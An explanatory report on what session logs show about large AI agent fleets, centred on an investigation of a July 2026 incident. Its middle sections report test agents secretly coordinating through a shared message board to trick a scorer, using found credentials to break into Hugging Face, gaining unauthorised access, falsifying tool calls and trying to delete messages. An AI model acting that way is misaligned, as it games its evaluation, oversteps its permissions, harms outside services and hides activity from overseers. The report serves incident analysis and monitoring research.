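# What logs can and cannot show about many AI agents running at once

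## What does a session log record, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can run code, query a database or send an e-mail as well as write text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines an agent as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions", and counts messages to other agents as actions. Companies now run hundreds or thousands of copies of an agent at once. They mostly keep a separate log for each run, so anyone who wants to know whether the copies worked together, or how much they spent in total, has to combine many logs.

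An *instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own tools and context (the text it works from). A *session* is one run of an instance, from first instruction to end. The *operator* is the person or organisation that instances run for, and a *fleet* is all the instances that run during a period under one operator or on one platform. *Telemetry* is data that a system automatically records about its own operation.

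### How an agent runs, and how a fleet comes about

A model acts through a surrounding program, which engineers call the harness. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with text, a request to use one or more tools, or both. The harness runs any requested tools and sends back the results, and the model replies again. In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building such programs, this loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool or when the loop reaches a limit on turns or spending.

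GitHub's *The agent loop*, which describes the company's own coding agent, explains that each pass through the loop makes exactly one call to the model and sends it the full history of the conversation. The company that serves the model therefore receives a session of fifty passes as fifty requests, each repeating most of the one before. When the history nears the model's input limit, Anthropic's harness replaces older messages with a summary, a step engineers call compaction.

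An operator can end up running many instances in two ways. The first is when one agent delegates to others. In OpenAI's agent service, a main agent can create subagents, by default up to six at once, each with its own context. If the job involves files, they all work on the same ones, and they inherit the credentials for any outside tools the operator has connected. The second is when a timer, a customer's request or an employee starts unrelated jobs. Nobody coordinates these jobs, but they may well share a model, instructions and a database, so they may behave alike.

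### One session and its log

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles failed e-mails. An employee asks it to find out why order 7731 got no confirmation, and to send one. The shop's log has the kinds of fields that current platforms record. Every row also includes the session identifier s-41, the trace identifier t-9c and the name of the shop's account.

| Time | Step | Content | Tokens in / out |
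|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Prompt | "Why did order 7731 get no confirmation? Please send it." | |
| 09:14:02–06 | Model call 1 | Requests the tool *look_up_order* | 2,100 / 60 |
| 09:14:06–07 | Tool call c-1 | Result: paid; confirmation failed | |
| 09:14:07–10 | Model call 2 | Requests *read_mail_log* | 2,300 / 70 |
| 09:14:10–40 | Tool call c-2 | Error: no answer after 30 seconds | |
| 09:14:40–43 | Model call 3 | Requests *read_mail_log* again | 2,400 / 50 |
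| 09:14:43–45 | Tool call c-3 | Result: mail server down at 02:10 | |
| 09:14:45–48 | Model call 4 | Requests *send_email* | 2,600 / 80 |
| 09:14:48–49 | Tool call c-4 | Result: server accepted message m-5520 | |
| 09:14:49–52 | Model call 5 | Final answer to the employee | 2,750 / 90 |
| 09:14:52 | End | Success; five model calls | 12,150 / 350 |

Providers count and bill text in tokens, which are fragments of words. The whole conversation contains fewer than 3,000 tokens, but the session total is 12,150 input tokens because the harness resends the earlier part of the conversation with every call. Readers need to know what a log field counts to interpret even a simple sum of its values.

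AWS's *Understand observability for agentic resources in AgentCore*, which covers Amazon's service for hosting agents, arranges such records in three tiers. A *span* records one timed step, including its start, end, outcome and the larger step it belongs to. A *trace* is the tree of spans that share one identifier, and it normally covers all the work done to answer one request. A *session* holds one or more traces. In the shop's log, trace t-9c has a root span of 50 seconds with nine spans beneath it, five for model calls and four for tool calls. If the employee asks a follow-up question, session s-41 gains a second trace. The *transcript* records the session's messages, tool calls, tool results and, if saved, the model's written reasoning. It corresponds roughly to the "Content" column in the table, and the rest of the table is telemetry.

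Platforms use "session" and related terms differently. In Snowflake's *Monitor Cortex Agent requests*, a conversation is a "thread", and "session" means a database session, which can include many threads. OpenAI's *Agents API* defines a session as "a durable instance of an agent" that can keep receiving new tasks. Session counts from different platforms may therefore not be comparable. OpenTelemetry, an open standard on which many of these products build, supplies a common vocabulary, but its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires a conversation identifier only when one is available. The vocabulary is still in development, and the *Generative AI semantic conventions* now have their own repository, so field names may change.

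### What is missing from the log

Under default settings, much of the "Content" column would be blank. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because such text is sensitive and bulky. The arguments and results of tool calls are also optional. By default, telemetry from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, likewise records the length of a prompt but not its wording. For each tool call, it records the duration, whether the call succeeded, and the size of the input and result in bytes. From these records alone, the shop could establish that the instance sent something at 09:14:48 and that the call succeeded, but not who the message was sent to or what it contained. The transcript may still exist elsewhere, such as on the machine where the agent ran, but only if somebody kept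 it.

Logs record an agent's actions more often than its reasons. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. They say this is because software can observe a tool call directly, whereas somebody has to expose the reasoning on purpose. Claude Code's telemetry records whether a rule or a person approved a tool call, but its records of the model's replies exclude the reasoning blocks. The shop's log likewise doesn't record why the instance tried the mail log a second time.

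A session log can easily miss work that an agent delegates. A subagent in Anthropic's kit returns only its final response, so the main agent's context contains a summary instead of the subtask's steps. With tracing on, the subagent's spans appear beneath the tool call that created it, and the whole chain of delegation forms one trace. This is about as complete as current practice gets, but tracing in Claude Code is off by default. OpenAI's event stream reports the creation of each subagent but can omit the text of messages between agents, and a reader has to retrieve each subagent's saved history separately. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so following one request means joining the logs of all the agents it reached. This sort of tracing doesn't link unrelated jobs, because they share no parent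 step.

Logs also have gaps, which matter more for a fleet than for a single session because they add up in any total. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* says that token counts can be empty when unknown, that missing usage does not mean zero usage, and that the record does not show whether a command's output was cut short. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that some frameworks read part of the usage data themselves and never pass it on to telemetry. Telemetry can also disappear entirely, without warning. Anthropic notes that this happens in Cowork, another of its agent products, when an organisation restricts network traffic and the telemetry is sent to an address outside its approved list. On Agentverse, a hosting platform that *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examines, developers could fetch only a rolling window of recent log lines, with no searchable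 history and no combined view of what an agent did across interactions.

### Four places from which to take a log

Everything so far concerns the shop's own log. Other parties hold records of the same 50 seconds, and what each record contains depends largely on its *vantage point*, the place from which someone records the events.

The *model provider* is the company that runs the model. It receives every request, including the instructions, the history and any tool results the harness sends back, so Anthropic could draw a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers. But the company reports that it has no reliable way to link independent requests into sessions, so it had to study each call in isolation. The shop's second request begins with the text of its first, but matching requests on repeated text would miss some links, because compaction rewrites the history and subagents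 start with a fresh one. It would also create false links, because hundreds of separate jobs can open with identical instructions.

A provider also sees little of what happens afterwards. Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades its model ordered took place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were tests. A person may also review an agent's work in a step that doesn't involve the model, which the provider wouldn't see. A provider sees much more when it also runs the harness. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code workflow from start to finish, but Claude Code is only one product, and its use is heavily skewed towards programming.

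The *operator* knows what each job was for. It can keep full transcripts, turn on recording of content that is left out by default, and check the logs of its own tools. It cannot see anyone else's instances, even those working on the same website in the same minute. It doesn't automatically have a good view of its own instances either. On Amazon's service, for example, an operator gets traces of its agents only after adding recording code to them.

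*Shared infrastructure* means the gateways, hosting platforms, networks and operating systems that many instances use. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe methods that record traffic there. One uses probes in the operating system's kernel to capture exchanges with the model and their effects on the machine, without changing the agent's code. Another records traffic at a gateway between agents and outside tools. These methods catch activity that nobody thought to log from inside the agent. But their records contain less information about the agent, so an analyst has to work out which instance, on which task, made a given connection. Only a few of the methods in the survey combine these records with logs from inside the agent.

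An *outside service* is whatever the agent acts on, such as a website, a bank, a code repository or, in the example, the company that delivers the shop's mail. Its log records the effect of the agent's action. The shop knows only that a server accepted message m-5520, while the mail company knows whether the message reached the customer or bounced. The mail company's log also includes an account name, a network address and a time, but no prompt or transcript, and quite possibly no sign that the sender was an AI agent.

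### Four kinds of question about a fleet

If the shop runs 300 such sessions in a morning, one for each failed confirmation, people might ask four kinds of questions about them, each harder to answer than the one before.

1. *Totals over all sessions.* How many e-mails did the fleet send, and how many tokens did it use? Nobody has to link one session to another for this. Anthropic worked at this level when it analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. What the answer does require is *coverage*, the share of the relevant activity that the logs contain, and a sensible unit of counting. Anthropic's sample of tool calls, for instance, over-represents agents that make many calls per job.

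2. *Totals per operator.* How many of the e-mails that agents sent through one mail company came from this shop? Here each record needs a *join key*, a value that appears in two records and allows somebody to link them, such as an account number or a credential. Some systems pass an identifier from service to service for the purpose. Keys can mislead: an operator with three accounts looks like three operators, and when employees call on Claude from a shared channel, the session runs under the organisation's common identity, so Anthropic advises against using the user fields to identify who asked.

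3. *Relations between sessions.* Did one session start another, send it a message, or read a file that it had left behind? Investigators had to ask this about some 1,200 agents after an incident in July 2026. Good records of both sessions may not settle it, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a log must also preserve who took part in an exchange and how they were connected. Subagents that share a set of files can influence one another without sending any message for a log to capture.

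4. *Explanations of those relations.* Suppose that 40 of the 300 sessions send the same unusual apology, and that all 40 had opened a shared folder where an earlier session had saved it. They may have copied it. It is also possible that one model, given one set of instructions and one kind of problem, would have written the same apology 40 times with the folder empty. To choose between these an analyst needs the relations of the third kind and, on top of them, an estimate of how alike the sessions would have been without any contact.

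## What did investigators recover from the logs of 1,200 agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, starting on 7 July, and meant each to work alone, without open internet access.

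OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks noticed that they shared a store of software packages with other agents, and began leaving one another messages there. They used these messages to look for ways to fool the test's scoring program. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them in the shared store. Agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

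The most detailed reconstruction of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated for six days on OpenAI's premises. Counting each instance with its own transcript as one agent, they found about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

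### One intruder or 700

Hugging Face had an outside service's view of the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributes it to "an autonomous AI agent system" that worked through many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The company had logged more than 17,000 events but did not yet know which model was behind them.

Hugging Face published a fuller timeline at the end of July, and the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The company had recovered about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, that took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Much of this recovery was due to luck. The agents had taken over a sandbox that a customer was renting from a cloud company and used it as a staging point. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face managed to retrieve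 logs from that sandbox, which it then matched with its own server logs.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. More than a quarter of the actions therefore came before any agent had entered Hugging Face's production systems, and the company's own servers probably held little trace of them.

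Even with this material, Hugging Face described a single attacker, "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models", as quoted by the forum user skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company probably described only one because the commands passed through the staging point. When hundreds of agents send commands through one machine, its log lists commands that seem to come from one very busy source. The log may contain nothing to show that two neighbouring commands came from different agents.

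OpenAI was much better placed, because it was the model provider, the operator and the owner of the shared package store, and it had early warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator access. It rebuilt the store and resumed its tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that time that the message board existed or what the agents' messages meant.

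So somebody at the company had linked the sessions to one another two weeks before the break-in, which means a lack of logs was not the obstacle. The alerts were about a network scan and then a broken service, and the response dealt with those.

The counts of 1,200 and 700 came only in August. The 1,200 comes from a text search that found the message board's name in 1,196 transcripts. For the 700, a language model read the transcripts and labelled those in which an agent attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly meant to help the attack, such as looking for exposed credentials. METR gives no error rate for these labels, so the 700 is less certain than the 1,200.

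Hugging Face and METR saw different evidence, which also affected the motives they inferred. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR could read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. It had an AI analyst label 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. The analyst could give an agent more than one label, and it labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier runs. When it had to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and the solutions or records for about 30. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and thinks the two motives were often hard to separate. Hugging Face's guess was therefore not far off, but the two motives would have been very hard to tell apart from a list of commands.

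### How two companies found that they had the same case

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring alert about unusual use of access rights led OpenAI's responders to another ExploitGym run. They traced a file to an account on an outside storage service, where agents had been keeping tools and stolen data. On 20 July, while other responders were removing accounts that agents had created, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that storage account and contacted Hugging Face about them.

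Hugging Face had already revoked two of them in response to its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment when OpenAI found out it was responsible. Hugging Face then reported two further matches from its investigation, the host name of OpenAI's package store and the same storage account.

These join keys differ in strength. A credential is a long random string, so two investigators won't both have the same one by coincidence. But agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too, and OpenAI says the match made a common incident possible. The host name is much stronger evidence because it belonged to a service inside OpenAI. Both companies' evidence also led to the same storage account. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

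The connection came from a fairly routine security request four days after Hugging Face had gone public, not from an automatic system. It depended on both companies having kept the relevant values and being willing to compare them.

### From 20 million entries to 70,000 messages

METR started with the message board. Agents wrote their messages as folder names in the package store, and OpenAI copied the relevant part of the store on 20 July. The copy contained about 20 million files and folders. METR kept the roughly 1.2 million whose names began with "zz", a prefix agents used consistently, probably because it put their messages at the top of a listing. METR examined the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher's help. These did not look like deliberate messages, although the vast majority seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on their tasks.

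Most of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files rather than messages. A folder name can hold only a limited amount of text, so agents shared files by cutting them into numbered pieces and posting each piece separately. METR looked for entries with a common beginning and a running number, put the pieces in order, and tested whether the result was a valid file. This way it assigned 1,048,169 entries to 5,855 files, an average of 179 pieces per file, and decoded 4,489 of the files. It sorted the remaining entries by the words that agents habitually put after the prefix, such as ASK, ANSWER or HOLD. About 82,000 entries fit no category, and METR suspects that most of these are stray pieces of files.

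The final number depends on what one counts as a message. METR counted about 63,000 messages that were not files, the sum of its categories for information, questions and results between 7 and 13 July. Adding coordination messages and automated logs brings the total to 70,288. METR's second count, built from the transcripts instead of the board, came to about 110,000, partly because it included messages that agents had tried and failed to post. METR's headline of "over 70,000 messages and files" is a reasonable rough estimate. Counting every raw entry as a message would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about seventeen.

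### How much of the activity the transcripts held

The board preserves what agents wrote, but not why they wrote it or who read it. METR needed transcripts to learn this, but it had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. On its first visit it received about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more. OpenAI had selected these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the staging point. This selection doesn't show how much relevant activity the search missed.

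METR's way of finding out would work for any fleet with a shared channel. One draws messages at random from the board and looks in the transcripts for the action that wrote each of them. The share of messages that can be traced is an estimate of the transcripts' coverage. This works because the two records are separate, so that when a transcript is missing, its messages are still on the board. (Both records came from OpenAI, so the method would not detect something that had disappeared from both. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction.)

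On its second visit, METR sampled 100 messages, judged that 15 of them concerned the Hugging Face attack, and could trace only 3 of the 15 to an author. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced 6 of the same 15. It then sampled 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for some missed matches, the set of 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

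An exact binomial interval indicates how much weight such samples can bear. Suppose an analyst traces k out of n messages. The lower end of the 95% interval is the coverage at which tracing k or more would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the coverage at which tracing k or fewer would. For 99 out of 100, the lower end p solves

100 · p⁹⁹ · (1 − p) + p¹⁰⁰ = 0.025,

which gives p = 94.6%. The same calculation for each sample gives the following intervals.

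| Transcripts | Sample | Traced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | 15 attack messages, METR's search | 3 (20%) | 4% to 48% |
| About 285 | The same 15, OpenAI's search | 6 (40%) | 16% to 68% |
| About 285 | About 300 attack messages, OpenAI | 25% | about 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 | 100 messages, traced to the exact action | 93 (93%) | 86% to 97% |
| About 1,300 | 100 messages, traced at least to an agent | 99 (99%) | 94.6% to 99.97% |

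METR could not have told from its own 15 messages whether it had a twentieth of the activity or nearly half. The larger sample settled the question. The change from 3 to 6 came only from a difference in effort, since the messages and transcripts were the same, so a message that nobody can trace may still be in the transcripts. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for messages that a poor search missed.

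Because coverage was low, METR warned after the second visit that it could be missing important events, and it remained very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With more transcripts, it learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out work to many of the others. METR had earlier taken the word for a stage of some large project.

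For the third visit, OpenAI used a different search, pulling every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's name followed by the prefix "zz". It returned 1,074 transcripts from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. With the earlier set, METR now had about 1,300 transcripts. Because this search selected agents by the channel they used, whether or not they did anything suspicious, it also included agents that had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

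METR then repeated its test with 100 new messages. An AI analyst found the exact action behind 93 of them. It attributed six more to an agent without finding the action, and it could not place the last one. METR's breakdown of the six lists seven cases, so there is a small error somewhere. Three messages were posted after the agent's transcript ends. Two came from activity missing from the transcript. A script probably posted another, and one has no explanation.

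METR concludes from this sample of 100 messages that the agents in its set produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. Both statements fit the sample, but the lower bound for the first estimate is 94.6%, so the sample is not quite large enough to support "well over". The intervals are also valid only if every match is correct. METR had told its AI analyst to try again with creative methods whenever it failed, which will produce more true matches and possibly some false ones.

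Even if investigators know who wrote 99% of the messages, they could still be missing many agents. The 1,200 agents wrote about 63,000 messages, an average of around 50 each. The remaining 1% would be about 630 messages, which could have come from a dozen typical agents or from several hundred that rarely posted. An agent that only read the board would not appear in a sample of messages at all, although the search for the board's name should have found its transcript.

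### When each action happened

To follow how a discovery spread, METR needed to know when agents read and acted on messages. The entries on the board were timestamped, but the transcripts had only approximate start and end times. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions with the time and computing power available.

METR therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for instance because it ran a command that prints the date or received a web response with the current time in it. In some cases it also used the time of an agent's first post. These moments served as anchors, and between two anchors METR assumed that every step took equally long. If step *a* happened at time T(a) and step *b* at time T(b), a step *i* between them gets the time

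T(i) = T(a) + (i − a) / (b − a) × (T(b) − T(a)).

Suppose an agent saw the time 12:00 at step 100 and 12:20 at step 140. Step 110 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 12:05. But if step 105 was a program that ran for 15 minutes and the other steps were quick, step 110 happened at about 12:16.

To test the method, METR hid one anchor at a time and estimated it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials the median error was about 12 seconds, nine in ten errors were under about a minute, and 99.8% were under five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. METR points out that the test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because anchors tend to cluster and the test covers only places with an anchor on either side. As a separate check, OpenAI retrieved the true times of 20 actions. Ten of these were between anchors, and METR's estimates for them were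 right to within a few minutes.

The times are accurate enough for charts of hourly activity, which is how METR mostly uses them. A time may be wrong by hours near the start or end of a transcript, or where clock readings are rare.

### What the data did not contain

Each agent worked in a container, a sealed-off environment on a larger machine. Containers occasionally reverted to an earlier state, which deleted the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but messages on the board survived. The two sampled messages from a lost stretch of activity came from a single agent, which wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it did not remember sending.

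METR estimates that resets removed 3–4% of these agents' activity after they had found the board. OpenAI had METR withhold part of that calculation, so outsiders cannot check it, but the figure agrees with the results of the tracing. Resets came in waves, and two of the larger ones fell late on 10 July and early on 11 July, as the attack on Hugging Face was starting, so the share of activity missing from this most important period could be higher than the average. An unknown share of the transcripts also seem to end too early, and about 7% contain tool calls that the agents had falsified.

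Agents had set up an earlier message board elsewhere in the package store about five hours before the main one, and some also used other parts of the store. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the store. METR considers this plausible but did not investigate it carefully. Some agents also exchanged files outside the store, on an external service or through datasets on Hugging Face. In METR's scans of the transcripts, these exchanges appeared to be a small minority of the communication.

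These limits compound. If the main board held 95% of the messages in the store, and the transcripts contain the exact action behind 93% of the board's messages, then investigators can trace about 88% of the store's messages back to the moment of writing. The share of all messages is lower by an unknown amount, because nobody has a count of those sent outside the store. The record of the broad course of events is still very full, and the missing part is unlikely to overturn METR's account of the board, but the record is a weaker basis for concluding that something never happened.

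### The price of reading it all

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed trees of subagents. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 of API credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR took no payment.

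Besides money, METR was constrained by time and by how many tokens it could process per minute. Its last visit lasted two days. OpenAI first allowed it 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. METR ran twelve searches for particular kinds of behaviour over its full set of transcripts. If the average transcript held five million tokens (an assumption, since OpenAI withheld the exact figures), twelve passes over 1,300 transcripts would take about 32 hours at the original limit and a little over three at the final one.

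The safety filters of commercial models also hindered both investigations. They blocked Hugging Face's requests because the logs it submitted were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters.

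The AI analysts were fast but often wrong. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten hits, but only three to six were genuine. METR expects that most of the 351 entries its search found for one type of automated message on the board are false positives. The model that sorted messages by project could not reliably distinguish attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer, so METR merged the two categories.

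Some of the errors were systematic. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked by METR to review the case, suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol might have overstated how worrying it was, since the other agents on the board had approved the action.

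About 5% of the agents in the incident were themselves instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that its analysts misled it on purpose. It didn't notice them doing so but isn't confident that it would have. People could do only limited checking because the analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and short extracts from the transcripts made little sense without context. METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time it had without AI.

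Some of METR's findings are therefore more secure than others. Someone else could repeat the mechanical procedure that counts the transcripts containing the board's name, or the entries that form a valid file, on the same data. Statements about how many agents attacked, what they wanted or how well they cooperated depend on a model's judgement.

### What stayed unknown

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysts had classified as the main coordinators of the attack. Hugging Face's record shows this only as a fall from 7,677 actions on one day to 3,892 on the next. METR suspects that an outside process shut the agents down, because their messages had not mentioned a time when many of them would run out of budget, but it does not know. These agents probably never got to submit their work, so it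 is also unknown whether the cheating would have succeeded.

METR did not match its 700 agents to the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, and it relied on the two companies' own timelines for the technical sequence of the break-in. Readers of its report therefore cannot link most of the attacker's steps inside Hugging Face to a particular agent.

The investigation also covered a limited period. When OpenAI rebuilt the package store on 6 July, the messages then on the board were lost, and METR saw only one transcript from before that date. METR's remit excluded events after 13 July and any attacks on targets other than Hugging Face. Later events could still have affected the earlier evidence, because agents gained far-reaching access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. METR saw agents try to delete messages and never saw one succeed, but it had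 no transcripts from 19 July. It also did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, which OpenAI examined in a review of past training runs.

No exact figure for the size of the whole fleet is public. OpenAI has said only that it launched tens of thousands of agents. The 1,200 that found the board would be 6% of a fleet of 20,000, but only 1.5% of a fleet of 80,000. METR received transcripts that mentioned the main board or showed signs of the intrusion, and did not randomly sample the rest. A group of agents that communicated only by another route and left Hugging Face alone would not have appeared in its data.

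## Which facts about a fleet follow from its separate logs?

METR could reconstruct much of the July incident because the agents had left a shared message board, which it could compare with their transcripts. An analyst often has only separate logs. Even when every log is complete and correct, it may be impossible to determine basic facts about the group from them.

Suppose two agents each choose between options A and B many times, and each log shows A half the time. At least three situations could produce these logs.

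| How the agents choose | Both A | Both B | Only agent 1 chooses A | Only agent 2 chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They always match | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| They never match | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| They choose independently | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In every row, each agent chooses A half the time. An analyst who knows only these two separate frequencies can't tell perfect imitation from perfect avoidance. Watching longer only makes the two 50% estimates more precise. To tell the rows apart, the analyst needs the *joint* frequencies, the share of cases in which each combination of choices occurs.

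### What two separate frequencies imply

Separate frequencies do rule some things out. Let p be the share of the time that agent 1 is active, and q the share for agent 2. The share of the time that both are active must lie within the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q).

The upper bound holds because the two agents can't be active together for longer than the less active one is active. The lower bound is above zero when p and q add up to more than 100%. The agents' active periods then total more than the available time, so they must overlap by at least the excess.

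If two agents are each active 30% of the time, both could be active at once anywhere from 0 to 30% of the time. If they were independent, this overlap would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. An analyst who reports 9% from the two frequencies alone has assumed independence, which is usually what is in doubt. The overlap must be between 40% and 70% if each agent is active 70% of the time, and between 90% and 95% if each is active 95% of the time, so the bounds are tight for agents that are almost always active.

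The bounds on how often agents act together are also narrow in absolute terms for rare behaviour, but they can still include very different rates. If two agents each make an odd request in 0.1% of minutes, they both make it in the same minute between 0% and 0.1% of the time. If they act independently, the figure is 0.0001%. The upper bound is a thousand times higher, and the agents' separate frequencies are compatible with both.

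Readers of published statistics face the same problem. Anthropic classed 0.8% of the 998,481 tool calls in its sample as apparently irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, and found signs of a human in the loop for 73%. From these percentages, a reader can conclude only that between zero and about 8,000 calls were apparently irreversible and showed no signs of a human in the loop. If the two properties were independent, the number would be about 2,200. Anthropic could count these calls directly, because it has both labels for each call.

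An analyst can also make such a count from the logs of two agents if they contain accurate times, by lining up the logs and counting the minutes in which both agents were active. A task number or any other join key that pairs the rows of the two logs works as well. Separate logs therefore preserve the joint information unless somebody reduces each log to a frequency or the rows contain nothing that allows an analyst to pair them.

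### Which totals need linking

An analyst can compute a sum over the online shop's 300 sessions without linking them, because the sum is the same whether the sessions copied one another, took turns or had no contact. However, each event must be counted only once. Message m-5520 appears in both the shop's log and the mail company's log, so an analyst who adds up logs from different vantage points needs a join key to avoid counting events twice.

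The average number of agents active at once depends only on how much of the time each one is active, but the peak also depends on when they are active. If 300 agents are each active 30% of the time, an average of 90 are active at once, whatever their timetable. The peak may be only 90 if they work in shifts, but it is 300 if they all start together. Detecting a sudden joint burst of activity therefore requires the timestamps.

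Linking is also necessary for counting distinct operators. If two platforms have 1,000 operators each, the number of different operators is

1,000 + 1,000 − (number on both platforms),

which can be anything between 1,000 and 2,000. Totals per operator are more uncertain still. A hundred accounts that send ten e-mails each could belong to a hundred operators or to one. The sum is 1,000 either way, but a single operator with all hundred accounts would break a limit of 500 e-mails per operator, while a hundred separate operators would each stay far below it.

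Two platforms that don't want to exchange their customer lists might hope to estimate the overlap from a short summary. Huang, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Joins on Samples*, a study of how to combine samples from two databases, draw on a theorem that limits this. Each side holds a set of k items, t of which are in both sets, and one side sends the other a single message. To estimate t with a relative error of at most δ, and to succeed at least two times in three, the message needs on the order of

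k / (t · δ²)

bits or more. Take a million accounts on each platform and an acceptable error of 10%. If 100,000 accounts are on both, the formula gives 1,000 bits. If only 100 are, it gives a million bits, or one for every account on the list. The theorem leaves a constant factor open, so these are orders of magnitude, but the dependence on t is bad news for investigators. Two companies with the same intruder will typically share very few identifiers, like the handful that connected OpenAI's case to Hugging Face's. Finding such a small overlap takes something close to a comparison of the full lists, or a good idea of which few values to compare.

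### What sampling does to links

METR's investigation cost roughly $300 in computing per transcript, so a company with millions of sessions will probably want to examine a sample. Sampling works well for estimating sums. If the company keeps each session with a probability of 1%, it can estimate the total for all sessions by multiplying the sample's total by 100.

A 1% sample of transcripts works badly for studying relations between sessions, because the two sides of an exchange are in different sessions. If the company decides independently whether to keep each session, the chance that it keeps both sides is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The July board carried about 63,000 messages that were not files. If each had had one author and one reader, a 1% sample would have held both sides of about six of them.

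An analyst can avoid most of this loss by sampling on a join key. Huang and colleagues describe the standard method, which database researchers call universe sampling. A hash function turns each key, such as an operator's account number, into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for that key. The company keeps a record if its key's number is 0.01 or less. This keeps every session from about 1% of operators, and therefore about 1% of the exchanges between sessions of the same operator. Two platforms that use the same function and threshold will keep the same operators without exchanging lists. Huang and colleagues proved that no method with the same sampling rate can guarantee a larger share of matched pairs.

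| Method | Sessions kept | Exchanges within one operator kept with both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Each session independently, at 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% of operators, then 10% of their sessions independently | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% of operators, with all their sessions | 1% on average | 1% |

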